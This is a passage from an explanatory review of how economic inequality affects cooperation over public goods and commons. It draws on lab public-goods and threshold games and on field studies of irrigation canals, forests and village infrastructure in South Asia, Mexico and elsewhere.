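If people mainly disliked unequal earnings, the rich would give a larger share than the poor, because giving moves money from them to the others. Suchon and Théroude suggest instead that people care about their own money and about matching the share they expect others to give. If *ŝ* is that expected share, *e* the player's endowment, *a* the marginal per capita return (MPCR) and γ the strength of the wish to conform, the player gives the share

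*ŝ* − (1 − *a*) × *e* / (2γ).

Rich players fall further below the share they expect others to give, because each percentage point is more tokens for them. Suppose *a* is 0.4, γ is 60 and everyone expects the others to give 60% of their tokens. Players with 20 tokens each then give 50%. If some have 30 tokens and others 10, the rich give 45% and the poor 55%. People may also expect less cooperation in an unequal group. If they expect 55%, the rich give 40% and the poor 50%. The poor then give the same share as they would in an equal group and the rich give 10 points less, which is roughly the pattern in the data.

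The model fits less well at the start of the game. It implies that more inequality should widen the gap between rich and poor from the first round, but Suchon and Théroude found that it did so only in later rounds. Players may therefore have been reacting to what they saw others do.

The table also has limitations. Most of the experiments randomly assigned people to be rich or poor, but the amount of inequality varied mainly between experiments, which differed in other ways too. Only one of the 24 had an average Gini coefficient above 0.33, so the last row depends heavily on that experiment. And in experiments where players could punish each other, both rich and poor gave a smaller share as inequality grew, though the rich cut theirs by more.

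### Why reciprocity needs some equality

Players who meet repeatedly can make cooperation worthwhile by cooperating only while others do. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues showed why this works badly if one player has much more than the other.

Suppose two players have 100 tokens between them each round, and the experimenter multiplies each contribution by 1.6 and divides the result equally. If both give everything, each gets 80. With 50 tokens each, a player who keeps everything gains 10 this round but loses 30 in every later round once the partner also stops giving. Full cooperation is possible if the discount factor is at least 0.25. With 75 and 25 tokens, the richer player gains 15 by keeping everything and loses 5 in each later round, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.75. A player with 90 tokens would end each round with 80 under full cooperation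 and 90 without it, so no threat from the poorer player can make full cooperation worthwhile, however patient the richer player is.

Hauser and colleagues proved more generally that full cooperation becomes impossible in any game of this kind once one player has too much of the total endowment. If the players are equally productive and returns are linear, equal endowments always sustain cooperation at least as well as unequal ones.

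This changes when some players are more productive. A player whose tokens the experimenter multiplies by 1.9 gets back 0.95 from each token given, and so has little to gain by keeping it. A player with a multiplier of 1.3 gets back only 0.65. Giving the first player more of the tokens therefore puts them in the hands of the player who is less tempted to keep them. It also means that if both players give the same share of their tokens, the total return is larger, because more of the tokens have the higher multiplier. Hauser and colleagues use the term aligned inequality for cases where the more productive player also has the larger endowment.

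In an online test of the idea, 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. The table lists the richer player first, or the more productive one if endowments were equal. The surplus is the pair's earnings minus its endowments, as a percentage of those endowments.

| Treatment | Endowments | Multipliers | Lowest discount factor for full giving | Share given | Surplus |
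|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

The theory predicts the pattern well. After round 20, each further round had a 50% chance of happening. By the theory, that chance was high enough to sustain full giving in the three treatments where people gave most, but too low in the other two.

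Pairs with aligned inequality, in which the more productive player had more tokens, gave about the same share as equal pairs. Their surplus was larger because more of the tokens they gave were multiplied at the more productive player's higher rate. Aligned inequality therefore avoided the harm that unequal endowments usually do, but it did not make people more cooperative than equality did.

Under aligned inequality, starting with less hardly reduced the poorer player's earnings. The less productive player started with 25 tokens and earned 70.8 a round, compared with 72.2 for an equally productive player who started with 50. Under misaligned inequality, the poorer player earned 43.5 and the richer one 79.5. Many of the richer players in that condition gave the same number of tokens as their partner, rather than the same share of what they had. In 12.4% of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens,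 which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had.

### How much inequality is best?

Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, worked out the most resilient and the most efficient divisions of endowments for groups of any size. The most resilient division allows full cooperation at the lowest possible discount factor, while the most efficient one produces the highest total payoff that players can sustain. Both give more to more productive players, but the efficient division is usually more unequal.

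For two players with multipliers of 1.9 and 1.3, their formulas give these results.

| Tokens held by the more and the less productive player | Lowest discount factor for full giving | Total payoff if both give everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.37 | 160 |
| 69 and 31 | 0.17 | 171 |
| 75 and 25 | 0.23 | 175 |
| 92 and 8 | 0.88 | 185 |
| 93 and 7 | Impossible | – |

The most resilient division is about 69 to 31. A division of 92 to 8 produces a total 8% higher, but players then have to be very patient, and full cooperation becomes impossible if the richer player gains one more token. When Hübner and colleagues simulated players who learned by trial and error and sometimes made mistakes, the best division was about 79 to 21. With more errors or weaker learning, the best division tended to be closer to 69 to 31.

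Larger groups need more equality to be resilient. In a pair, the two players lose 5% and 35% of each token they give, so the less productive player is much more tempted to free-ride. In a group of 100 with the same multipliers, each gets back less than 2% of what they give, so the more productive player is almost as tempted as the less productive one. Hübner and colleagues' upper limit implies that the most resilient division for such a group gives the richest member only about 1% more than the poorest. The case for aligned inequality therefore depends partly on groups being small. These results come from theory and simulation, and they assume that somebody knows how productive each member is.

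### Linear and threshold goods compared

Wang and colleagues tested whether aligned inequality would still help if the group had to reach a threshold. They ran 16 treatments with more than 1,600 students in Beijing. In the two-player games, either each player had 24 tokens or one had 36 and the other had 12. Players kept the same partner for at least 20 rounds, then played again with a new partner in the opposite role.

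In the linear game, the results were much like those of Hauser and colleagues. Pairs gave about 70% of their tokens under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality, and gave least, about 55%, under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality, compared with 26.1% when only endowments differed and 18.3% under misaligned inequality. People tended to give more after their partner had given more, as reciprocity would predict.

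Groups of four also had the largest surplus under aligned inequality, but their members gave similar shares whether inequality was aligned, misaligned or absent. The larger surplus therefore came from how productive the tokens were, not from greater willingness to give.

In the threshold game, each player received 20 tokens if the pair's contributions, after multiplication, reached a set level, and nothing otherwise. The pair could always reach that level if both gave half their endowment. Pairs with unequal endowments reached it less often than pairs with equal endowments, and ended with a smaller surplus, even when the richer player was also more productive.

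Unequal players can find it difficult to cooperate because they can disagree about what division is fair. In the version where a pair needs 24 tokens in total and neither player has a multiplier, two players with 24 tokens each can both give 12, which is the same number of tokens and the same share of what they have. If one has 36 tokens and the other has 12, giving equal numbers still means 12 each, but giving equal shares means 18 and 6.

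| Rule | Richer player gives | Poorer player gives | Richer player ends with | Poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| Equal final payoffs | 24 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Each follows the rule that suits them better of the first two | 12 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Nobody gives | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |

The richer player would rather give nothing than accept equal final payoffs. Either of the first two rules would leave both players better off than giving nothing. But if each player follows the rule they prefer, they give 18 tokens in total, miss the threshold and lose their contributions.

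Reciprocity is less useful here than in the linear game because if one player gives more, the other can give less and the pair will still reach the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that a player's contribution was either weakly related to what the partner had given in the previous round or lower when the partner had given more.

Pairs with unequal endowments did worst in the first few rounds, when many gave too much or too little in total. Later they often settled on giving half their endowments. In groups of four, success rates stayed low, perhaps because more people's expectations had to fit together.

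Other experiments with thresholds, several of which Suchon and Théroude summarise in an appendix, have had mixed results. Tavoni and colleagues (2011) found that inequality reduced contributions in a game about avoiding dangerous climate change, that the rich gave more to reduce the inequality, and that communication helped unequal groups reach the target. But Vicens and colleagues (2018) and Waichman and colleagues (2021) found that unequal groups did no worse than equal ones. These three studies had Gini coefficients of 0.18 or less, compared with 0.25 in Wang and colleagues' unequal pairs, which may explain some of the difference. We would expect communication to help if the main problem is that people don't know which division the others have in mind.

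### Groups that choose what the richest member wants

Inequality can also make it easier for people to agree. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues asked groups of four to fund one of several public goods. Each group had 220 tokens in total, and each good needed 132. In unequal groups, the members started with 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens, so even the richest could not fund a good alone.

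In some treatments, each player had a different favourite, which paid that player a bonus of 39 if it succeeded and paid everyone else 27. When endowments also differed, groups tended to fund the richest member's favourite. They focused on it from the earliest rounds, even when the richest member was not yet the largest contributor. Players could not talk to or bribe one another. Corazzini and colleagues think the richest member's favourite served as a focal point, which people supported because they expected others to support it.

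The rich gave more than the poor, and their extra contributions offset most of the difference in endowments and in benefits. The richest member had the most influence over what the group chose, but also contributed the most.

These groups could agree partly because which good they chose mattered far less than agreeing on one. A player with 55 tokens who gave 33 to a successful good would earn 215 if it was their favourite and 203 if it was somebody else's, but only 110 if nobody gave anything. In Wang and colleagues' game, a richer player who accepted equal shares gained only 2 tokens by taking part, so holding out for a better deal was more tempting.

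### When one player would gain by paying alone

Olson expected a group to do better if one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. Some of Wang and colleagues' threshold treatments meet this condition, although the study did not set out to test it. A player whose contributions count three times can reach the threshold with relatively few tokens, and personally gains 20 tokens from success.

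| Treatment | Threshold | Cheapest way for one player to reach it alone | That player's gain | Success compared with other treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24 | 24 tokens | −4 | High |
| Unequal endowments | 24 | 24 tokens | −4 | Low |
| Unequal productivity | 48 | 16 tokens | 4 | High |
| Aligned inequality | 60 | 20 tokens | 0 | Low |
| Misaligned inequality | 36 | 12 tokens | 8 | Low |

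The groups in the third and fifth rows are privileged in Olson's sense, since each had a player who would gain by paying alone. One had a high success rate and the other a low one. Equal endowments predicted success better than the presence of such a player. In the last row, that player was the poorer one, who would have had to give all 12 tokens and end with 20 while the richer player ended with 56. Some people may have preferred missing the threshold to accepting such an unequal result.

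Under aligned inequality, the richer player was the only contributor in a substantial proportion of groups, a pattern Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. But the most common outcome in every treatment was for both players to give half their endowments, even where one of them could have reached the threshold alone with fewer tokens.

The result was different in the linear game. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, a player with a multiplier of 1.9 lost only 0.05 tokens for each token contributed, which is close to breaking even. Partners of such players gave 72.2% with equal endowments and 73.8% under aligned inequality, about the same as players in fully equal pairs. They should have given less if people reciprocate only when giving involves a sacrifice. People might respond differently to a player who profits from giving, and each player's contribution would be harder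 to notice in a larger group than in a pair.

Inequality seems to help most with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. Suchon and Théroude cite two experiments, by Kroll and colleagues (2007) and Cherry and colleagues (2013), in which unequal endowments helped groups decide who should contribute. Most of the rich players accepted that they should, perhaps because their wealth made them stand out.

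### Earned wealth and votes for fines

People may react differently to inequality if they think the rich deserve their wealth. *Luck or merit?* (Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 380 people in Britain, who played in groups of four, with 80 tokens for two players and 20 for the other two. In some groups, the larger endowments went to the players who had done best at translating letters into numbers. In others, they went to players chosen at random. In a third version, players knew only that either method was equally likely to have been used.

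Without punishment, the poor gave about 70% of their tokens and the rich 45–50%, whether their endowments came from merit or luck.

Other groups voted each round on a fine, which took 0%, 30%, 60% or 80% of whatever a player kept. If the group adopted any fine, each player also paid a fee of 4 tokens. Each token given returned 0.5 tokens to every group member (an MPCR of 0.5), so a fine of 60% or 80% made giving more profitable than keeping. When groups adopted either of these rates, both rich and poor players gave about 85–92% of their tokens. With an 80% fine, the poor earned about 82 tokens a round and the rich about 84, compared with 56–59 and 91–96 with no fine.

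The rich and the poor therefore had different interests in the rule, even though it increased the group's total earnings. On average, the poor voted for higher fines than the rich. This difference was statistically significant only when chance decided the endowments, and Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the poor are more willing to accept inequality based on merit.

The votes are weak evidence for that. The poor voted for nearly the same average fine whether inequality came from luck (42%) or merit (39%), and groups adopted high fines in around 30% of rounds in all three versions. The poor's contributions are better evidence. When the fine was zero or too low to deter free-riding, the poor gave 62% of their tokens if their poverty was due to chance, 78% if it was due to merit, and 82% if they did not know which.

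In Suchon and Théroude's data, by contrast, the poor gave a smaller share as inequality grew in experiments where people had earned their endowments, but not in experiments where they hadn't. Only six of the experiments involved earned endowments, so other differences between the experiments could explain this. Still, poor players may not always cooperate more readily when the rich have earned their advantage.

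### How unequal were the players?

The amounts at stake in these games were small. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, 800 tokens were worth a dollar, so a "rich" player had about nine cents to allocate each round. Chaudhuri and colleagues' rich players had 32 pence a round. Wang and colleagues paid about 64 yuan, or €9, for the whole two-player linear experiment. People might behave differently if they could lose their savings or their business by contributing.

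The rich players were also not very rich compared with the others. They had three times as much as the poor in the unequal groups studied by Wang and colleagues and by Hauser and colleagues, and four times as much in those studied by Chaudhuri and colleagues. The highest Gini coefficient in Suchon and Théroude's data was 0.51, which is lower than the Gini coefficient for income in Brazil or South Africa. Suchon and Théroude suggest that people facing extreme inequality might stop thinking about whether others are doing their share and think instead about how to divide the money.

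For two equally productive players with a multiplier of 1.6, Hauser and colleagues' theory predicts that full cooperation becomes impossible once one has more than four times as much as the other. The largest ratio in their experiment was three to one, so it did not test that prediction directly. Being rich also gave players no additional power in their game or in Wang and colleagues'. A player with 75 tokens could give or keep them, but could not use them to threaten the other player, hire a guard or change the rules.

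## Do villages with more economic inequality manage shared resources worse?

Most field studies find that more unequal villages manage shared resources somewhat worse than more equal ones, or no differently. Villagers can be far more unequal than the players in experiments, and have more to lose. But researchers can't assign villages to be equal or unequal, so they compare villages that may differ in other ways.

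### Irrigation systems

*Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson 2002) reviewed several studies that each covered many irrigation systems. These included Bardhan's study of India, Dayton-Johnson's of Mexico, Lam's of Nepal, and Tang's, which combined published case studies from 15 countries.

| Place | Systems | Measure of inequality | Result where inequality was greater |
|---|---|---|---|
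| Tamil Nadu, India | 48 | Gini coefficient of irrigated land | Worse canal maintenance; no clear difference in rule-breaking |
| Guanajuato, Mexico | 54 | Gini coefficient of irrigated land | Worse maintenance overall |
| Nepal | About 150 | Whether family incomes varied a lot | Worse water delivery and lower farm productivity; no clear difference in the state of the canals |
| Published case studies | 27 | Whether family incomes varied a little, moderately or a lot | Worse maintenance and more rule-breaking |

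Tang's results suggest a very large effect. Farmers followed the rules and maintained the system well in 89% of systems where incomes were similar, 75% where they varied moderately and 17% where they varied a lot. Since there were 27 systems, these percentages must represent 8 out of 9, 9 out of 12 and 1 out of 6. The sharp drop depends on only six systems. Tang could not tell how unequal incomes were in 20 others.

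The other three studies took account of other differences between systems. In Tamil Nadu, for example, Bardhan's *Water Community* (2000) reports that farmers also cooperated better where there were few of them, where guards monitored the water, or where they were in dispute with other villages over it.

Inequality can also affect the rules that farmers choose. Suppose two farmers, the first with three hectares and the second with one, share 100 units of water and eight days of canal cleaning. If they split both equally, each gets 50 units and works four days. If they split the water in proportion to their land, the first gets 75 units and the second gets 25, and splitting the work the same way means six days for the first and two for the second.

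In Mexico, more unequal irrigation systems were more likely to divide the water in proportion to land, and systems that did so were maintained worse. In Tamil Nadu, more unequal villages were more likely to divide the work that way, and villages that did so cooperated better. This may be because farmers compare the work they do with the water they get. If one farmer had three times as much land as another, and they divided the water by land but the work equally, the one with less land would do half the work for a quarter of the water.

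In *Determinants of collective action on the local commons*, Dayton-Johnson (2000) studied three kinds of maintenance: the shape of the canal sides, repair of the intakes that let water into the fields, and control of leaks. After controlling for the water rule, greater inequality was associated with better maintenance on two of the three. But unequal systems also tended to choose the rule associated with worse maintenance, and according to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, this outweighed the benefit. Someone who compared only systems with the same rule could therefore conclude that inequality helps.

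### Forests

Varughese and Ostrom (2001), in *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, studied 18 forest user groups in Nepal and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much the groups did together. Groups with larger wealth differences tended to do less together, but the correlation was modest. With only 18 groups, a negative correlation has to be stronger than about −0.47 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

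Varughese and Ostrom argued that groups can overcome their differences with well-designed rules, as long as the people who control the rules gain from improving them. Some groups created several kinds of membership, each with its own rights and duties. *Institutions and collective action*, another study of community forests in Nepal, also found no clear effect of inequality.

A much larger study did find that economic inequality, both within and between user groups, had consistently negative effects on forests. *Inequalities, institutions, and forest commons* (Andersson and Agrawal, 2011) analysed 228 cases from India, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda, Mexico and Bolivia. Inequality between groups did less harm where local institutions worked well.

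*Collective action for forest conservation* found some evidence that village forest councils in the Indian Central Himalayas protected pine forests better where people owned similar amounts of land, but no such evidence for broadleaved forests. The difference is puzzling because villagers have more reason to look after broadleaved trees, which provide fodder and bedding for their animals.

Naidu (2005), in *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, studied 54 communities in Himachal Pradesh, also in the Indian Himalayas, and found that cooperation was highest where differences in landholding were moderate. Naidu scored each community on how long it had managed its forest collectively, how many households came to meetings, and whether it carried out four tasks, such as planting trees and watching for rule-breakers. The published coefficients imply that a community with no differences in landholding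 would score about 0.6 lower than an otherwise similar community at the level of inequality where cooperation was highest, and the most unequal community would score about 1.4 lower. These effects are substantial, since actual scores ran from −1.4 to 1.5.

However, "moderate" has an unusual meaning here. Naidu divided households into those with less than 1 acre, 1 to 2.5 acres, and more than 2.5 acres, and used an index that is highest when half the households are in the bottom category and half in the top. Suppose that in one village 90% of households own half an acre and 10% own ten acres, while in another 50% own half an acre and 50% own three acres. The first village has a higher Gini coefficient than the second (0.59 compared with 0.36). But on Naidu's index the first village scores 0.36, the level at which cooperation peaks, while the second scores 1, the maximum. Naidu's result is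 therefore compatible with Olson's idea that a few large members can help a group.

The result is also fairly fragile. When Naidu controlled for differences in people's access to other kinds of work, the effect of landholding was no longer statistically significant. Naidu also excluded communities with serious conflicts, where inequality may have done the most harm.

### Roads, channels and walls in Pakistan

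In *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, Khwaja (2009) studied 132 small infrastructure projects in 99 randomly chosen communities in Baltistan, a mountainous region of northern Pakistan. The projects included irrigation channels, roads, flood defences and small hydroelectric plants. The government or a charity had helped to build each one, but the community alone was responsible for maintaining it. Engineers inspected the projects and estimated what percentage of each one's original condition remained. A score of 70 meant that restoring the project would cost 30% of the original investment.

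Khwaja found that inequality in landownership had a U-shaped effect on maintenance, which got worse as inequality rose from a low level, then improved again when inequality was high. Inequality in how much people gained from the project had the same U-shaped effect. This second result is easier to trust because 33 of the communities had two projects, so Khwaja could compare projects looked after by the same people. A village's history or level of trust can't explain why one of its projects is in better condition than the other. The result also fits Olson's argument about members with a large stake.

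A project's design often mattered more than the community's characteristics. Extensions of existing projects scored 42 points higher than new ones, and projects started by charities scored 24 points higher than those started by local government. A community leader's involvement added 7.5 points. Khwaja estimated that the best-designed project in the worst community would do as well as the worst-designed project in the best one. Unequal communities gained especially from simple projects and extensions of existing ones.

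By contrast, the World Bank's *Localizing Development* reports that a later study in Pakistan by Mansuri found inequality made little difference to maintenance after accounting for community participation, although it did affect how well people built the projects.

The curves in Baltistan and Himachal Pradesh bend in opposite directions, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Suppose one large landowner pays a worker to keep a channel clear and nobody else does anything. Khwaja's engineers would find a well-maintained channel, but the community would hardly be cooperating by Naidu's standards. High inequality may therefore reduce how many people help without reducing how much work gets done.

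Naidu also cites a study by Molinas of 104 peasant cooperatives in Paraguay, which performed best when inequality was moderate. Molinas suggested that in a very equal group nobody has a special reason to organise the others. In a very unequal one, the rich may block cooperation for their own gain, or the poor may have to leave for part of the year to find work.

### Wealth, stake and other ways to make a living

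Someone with a lot of land usually gains more from a canal than someone with little, but this may not be true of a forest. In Himachal Pradesh, every household in a community has the same right to use the forest, and many poor households depend on it because they can't afford to buy fuel or fodder.

Naidu therefore measured people's dependence on the forest separately from their wealth. Differences in dependence had no clear effect alone, but they made differences in wealth more harmful. The coefficients imply that cooperation peaks at 0.42 on the landholding index if everyone depends on the forest equally, but at 0.26 if differences in dependence are twice the average. This interaction was significant only at the 10% level, though Naidu (2009) came to the same conclusion in *Heterogeneity and Collective Management*. Naidu's explanation is that the people with most reason to look after the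 forest may not be the ones who can afford to.

Rich users may also lose interest in a commons when they have alternatives. *Designing collective action*, which draws on 25 years of data from 213 farming households in Tamil Nadu, argues that private wells made rich farmers less interested in shared irrigation. The state's free electricity for pumping benefits rich farmers most.

Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson give similar examples from other places. In Mali and Mauritania, owners of large herds, who often lived elsewhere, were less interested than small herders in preventing overgrazing. Industrial fishing boats can move on when a fishing ground runs out, while small-scale fishers have to stay. But sometimes poor people do the damage. In Senegal, refugees from Guinea, who were less likely than other peasants to own land, cut down trees to make charcoal for the cities. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson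 suggest that such migrants may take less care of a forest because they have few connections to the area. So we can't predict who will overuse a village's commons just from how unequal the village is, which the fishery model also implied.

### Starting a scheme and keeping it going

Most of these studies compare commons that people already manage, so they can miss cases where inequality prevented an agreement. The Texas shrimp fishery that Johnson and Libecap studied may be one such case, since its most productive shrimpers had reason to oppose equal quotas. Johnson and Libecap also thought separate quotas for each shrimper were impractical. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suggest this was because they would be too hard to monitor and enforce.

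Farmers also seem to have found it harder to organize where they were less equal. In Tamil Nadu, Easter and Palanisami studied ten groups that irrigated from small reservoirs, and found that farmers were more likely to form a water users' association where their farms were similar in size. Ten groups are too few to show much alone, but Jayaraman also found that a fairly equal village structure helped farmers in Gujarat form such an association.

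Inequality may instead help when a shared resource is expensive to set up. A dam is useless until it is finished, and perhaps only the rich can afford to finish it. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson cite Vaidyanathan's account of how local elites helped set up irrigation schemes in India, China and Japan. But those elites succeeded partly because they could make decisions for everyone else, so this is not clear evidence that unequal wealth helps without unequal power.

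### Which theoretical pattern fits best?

The best-supported pattern is that cooperation falls as inequality rises. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson conclude that in irrigation, inequality and other differences among users usually do harm or have no effect. Andersson and Agrawal's results suggest that the same is true of forests. None of the studies found the steady overall improvement with rising inequality that the simplest version of Olson's argument predicts.

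Some evidence, mainly from Baltistan, supports a U-shaped pattern. In Tamil Nadu, too, villages with low or high inequality had fewer conflicts over water than those in between. But canal maintenance in the same villages didn't follow this curve and just got worse as inequality rose. The evidence from Himachal Pradesh and Paraguay supports the opposite curve. With so few studies on each side, there is no good reason to expect either curve in a new place without knowing who benefits from the commons and who has to do the work.

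Even where unequal villages clearly do worse, inequality may not be the cause. Bad maintenance can itself create inequality. Suppose four farmers each irrigate one hectare, then neglect the canal until the two at the far end can water only half their land. The Gini coefficient of irrigated land rises from 0 to 0.17, although nobody has bought or sold a field. Such reverse causation is less of a problem in Mexico, where the land reform had fixed who owned what, and in Himachal Pradesh, where people mostly inherit their land. But a village's history could affect both its landownership and how well people work together. For example, a village once run by a harsh landlord might still have unequal farms and little trust.

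Differences in local institutions make it harder to identify the effect of inequality. In an earlier analysis of 319 observations from forest user groups, Andersson and Agrawal (2006) found that social and economic characteristics had no systematic link to changes in the forest until they accounted for local institutions. This adjustment could reveal a real effect if good institutions had been protecting the more unequal groups. But if inequality also makes good institutions harder to create, comparing groups with equally good institutions leaves out part of the harm. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow the same villages over time and record whether landownership or rules changed first.

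## When can the powerful take more than their share?

Wealth affects what people want from a commons and what they can contribute to it, but wealth alone doesn't let them take what others need. To do that, they need some kind of power. Some people can take first, usually because of where their land is. Others decide the rules, because they run the meetings, keep the accounts or deal with officials.

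### Water in exchange for labour

On many canals, water reaches the tail-enders even though the head-enders can take all they want first. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, argue that head-enders share because they need the tail-enders' labour. A traditional canal begins at its headworks, a dam of mud and wood that diverts water from a river. Farmers have to repair or rebuild the dam repeatedly, and those at the head rarely have enough labour to do this alone.

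Suppose a group of head-enders and an equally large group of tail-enders share 100 units of water. For each group, the first 60 units are worth 2 each, and any further units are worth only 0.5 each because the fields are already wet. Rebuilding the headworks takes 60 days' work a year, and each day's work reduces the gain of the group that does it by 1. Each group can spare at most 40 days, so neither can rebuild alone. If they split the work and the water equally, each group gets water worth 100 for 30 days' work, a gain of 70.

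Once the headworks are built, the head-enders could break the agreement and take all the water. Their water would be worth 140 instead of 100. But if the tail-enders refuse to work the next year, nobody gets any water, and the head-enders lose 70 a year from then on. Sharing is therefore worthwhile for the head-enders if their discount factor is at least 0.36.

Now suppose a donor pays for permanent concrete headworks that need only 10 days' work a year. The head-enders can manage that alone.

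| Arrangement | Head-enders' gain | Tail-enders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old headworks, work and water shared equally | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Permanent headworks, work and water shared equally | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Permanent headworks, head-enders do the work and take all the water | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The head-enders prefer the outcome in the last row, and the tail-enders can no longer gain leverage by withholding their labour. Together, the farmers end up slightly worse off than before, even though the new headworks save them 50 days' work a year.

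The tail-enders could offer to buy some water instead. The last 40 units are worth 20 to the head-enders but would be worth 80 to the tail-enders. A yearly payment of 50 would leave both groups better off and would again give the head-enders something to lose. To protect themselves, the tail-enders need to supply something that the head-enders can't easily replace, but it doesn't have to be labour.

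Being needed doesn't guarantee an equal share either. With the old headworks, the tail-enders have to supply at least 20 days' work, and they gain from this if they get more than 10 units of water. So head-enders who bargained hard enough could keep almost 90 units.

### Canals in Nepal

Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* describes a database of 231 irrigation systems in Nepal, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by government agencies. Farmers delivered adequate water predictably to the tail end of the system in 53% of cases, and agencies in 11%, even though most of the agencies' systems had steel gates and cement-lined canals. Farmer-managed systems also performed better overall after the researchers controlled for size, slope and other physical features.

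Systems with permanent headworks performed worse than those without, but systems with fully lined canals performed well, so modern engineering was not harmful in general. Lining stops water from seeping away before it reaches the tail of the canal. Permanent headworks reduce the need for tail-enders' labour, and that need had given them bargaining power. Ostrom also found that farmers tended to share water more equally where a canal needed a lot of labour.

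Other explanations fit the same facts. Farmers who rebuild their headworks every year have to meet to plan the work, and at those meetings they also discuss the water. Governments and donors often built permanent headworks without finding out who already had rights to what, and left the farmers to settle those rights themselves. Permanent headworks may therefore have hurt tail-enders by ending the meetings or overriding old rights, as well as by weakening their bargaining position. The comparison of systems can't separate these effects.

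Water fees could have replaced labour as the tail-enders' contribution. But Ostrom says that agencies did not collect the fees consistently or spend them on the canals they came from, so nobody running a canal depended on the farmers at its tail. Ostrom had used the same reasoning in an earlier article, *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action* (1994), to explain why many donor-funded improvements to irrigation did more harm than good.

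Arrangements based on labour can last a long time. *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal* (2025) describes a farmer-managed canal that is about 300 years old and waters 48 hectares for about 155 households. Members must own land, and they owe labour in proportion to their holdings. The case file relies on fieldwork from the 1980s, and a canal this old is not typical.

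### The irrigation game

In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012) studied how people behave when they differ only in their place in line for water. Villagers and students in Colombia and Thailand played a game in 32 groups of five. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to invest in a shared canal. The water supply rose with the group's total investment, but not in proportion. Investing 10 tokens or fewer produced no water, 16–20 produced 20 units, 21–25 produced 40, and 46 or more produced 100. The first player then took as much water as they liked, the second chose from what was left, and so on down to the fifth. A unit of water was worth the same as a token kept.

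Selfish players would invest nothing and end each round with the 10 tokens they started with. Players who cooperated fully could average 20.8. The groups averaged 14.4 over the first ten rounds, about 40% of the way from 10 to 20.8, although the players could not talk and kept the same positions throughout.

The first players took more than an equal share, and the others responded to how much they took. The group invested an average of 22.6 tokens in the round after the first player took 20% of the water or less, but only 17.7 after the first player took half or more. That drop of about five tokens is enough to cut the water from 40 units to 20.

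Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compare such players to the "stationary bandit" in Olson's later work on dictatorship. A roving bandit steals everything and moves on, while a stationary one leaves people enough to make it worthwhile to keep producing. The numbers above may explain why the first players didn't settle for equal shares. A fifth of 40 units is 8, and half of 20 units is 10, so a first player who always took half might do no worse than one who always took a fifth. Someone who could take a third of 40 units without upsetting the others would get about 13. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the threat of lower investment limited the first players' greed without making fairness their most profitable choice.

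Some people held back even when nobody could retaliate. The fifth player had no one downstream, so any water they left was wasted. Students in that position took all of it, but villagers left 27%, even though they were getting back less than they had invested. Several villagers said that there are always people further down, or that the trees and birds might need the last drops.

### Talking, fines and taking turns

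Cardenas, Rodriguez and Johnson (2010), in *Collective action for watershed management*, used a similar game with 355 people in Colombia and Kenya. After ten rounds, 21 of the 71 groups could talk face to face before each later round, though their decisions stayed private and their agreements were not binding. The table compares the first ten rounds, when no group could talk, with the last ten rounds of the groups that could.

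| Place in line | Invested, no talking | Water taken, no talking | Invested, talking | Water taken, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.3 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 17.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 12.2 |
| Third | 4.9 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Fourth | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Last | 4.3 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

When the players could talk, the first player took about as much water as before. But everyone invested more, so there was more water, and the first player's share fell from 39% to 31%. The last player's investment rose from 4.3 to 5.9 tokens, and the water they received rose from 2.2 to 6.7 units. After subtracting their investments, the last three players were each between 1.6 and 2.9 units a round better off than before, while the first was 0.1 worse off and the second 0.6. Talking therefore helped the players at the tail while taking little from those at the head, which may be part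 of why it worked.

Letting players talk didn't raise investment everywhere. Around the Coello River in Colombia, average investment rose from 5.4 tokens to 7.4, and 88% of players thought their group had reached an agreement. Around the Kapchorean River in Kenya, investment hardly changed, and only 35% thought their group had reached one.

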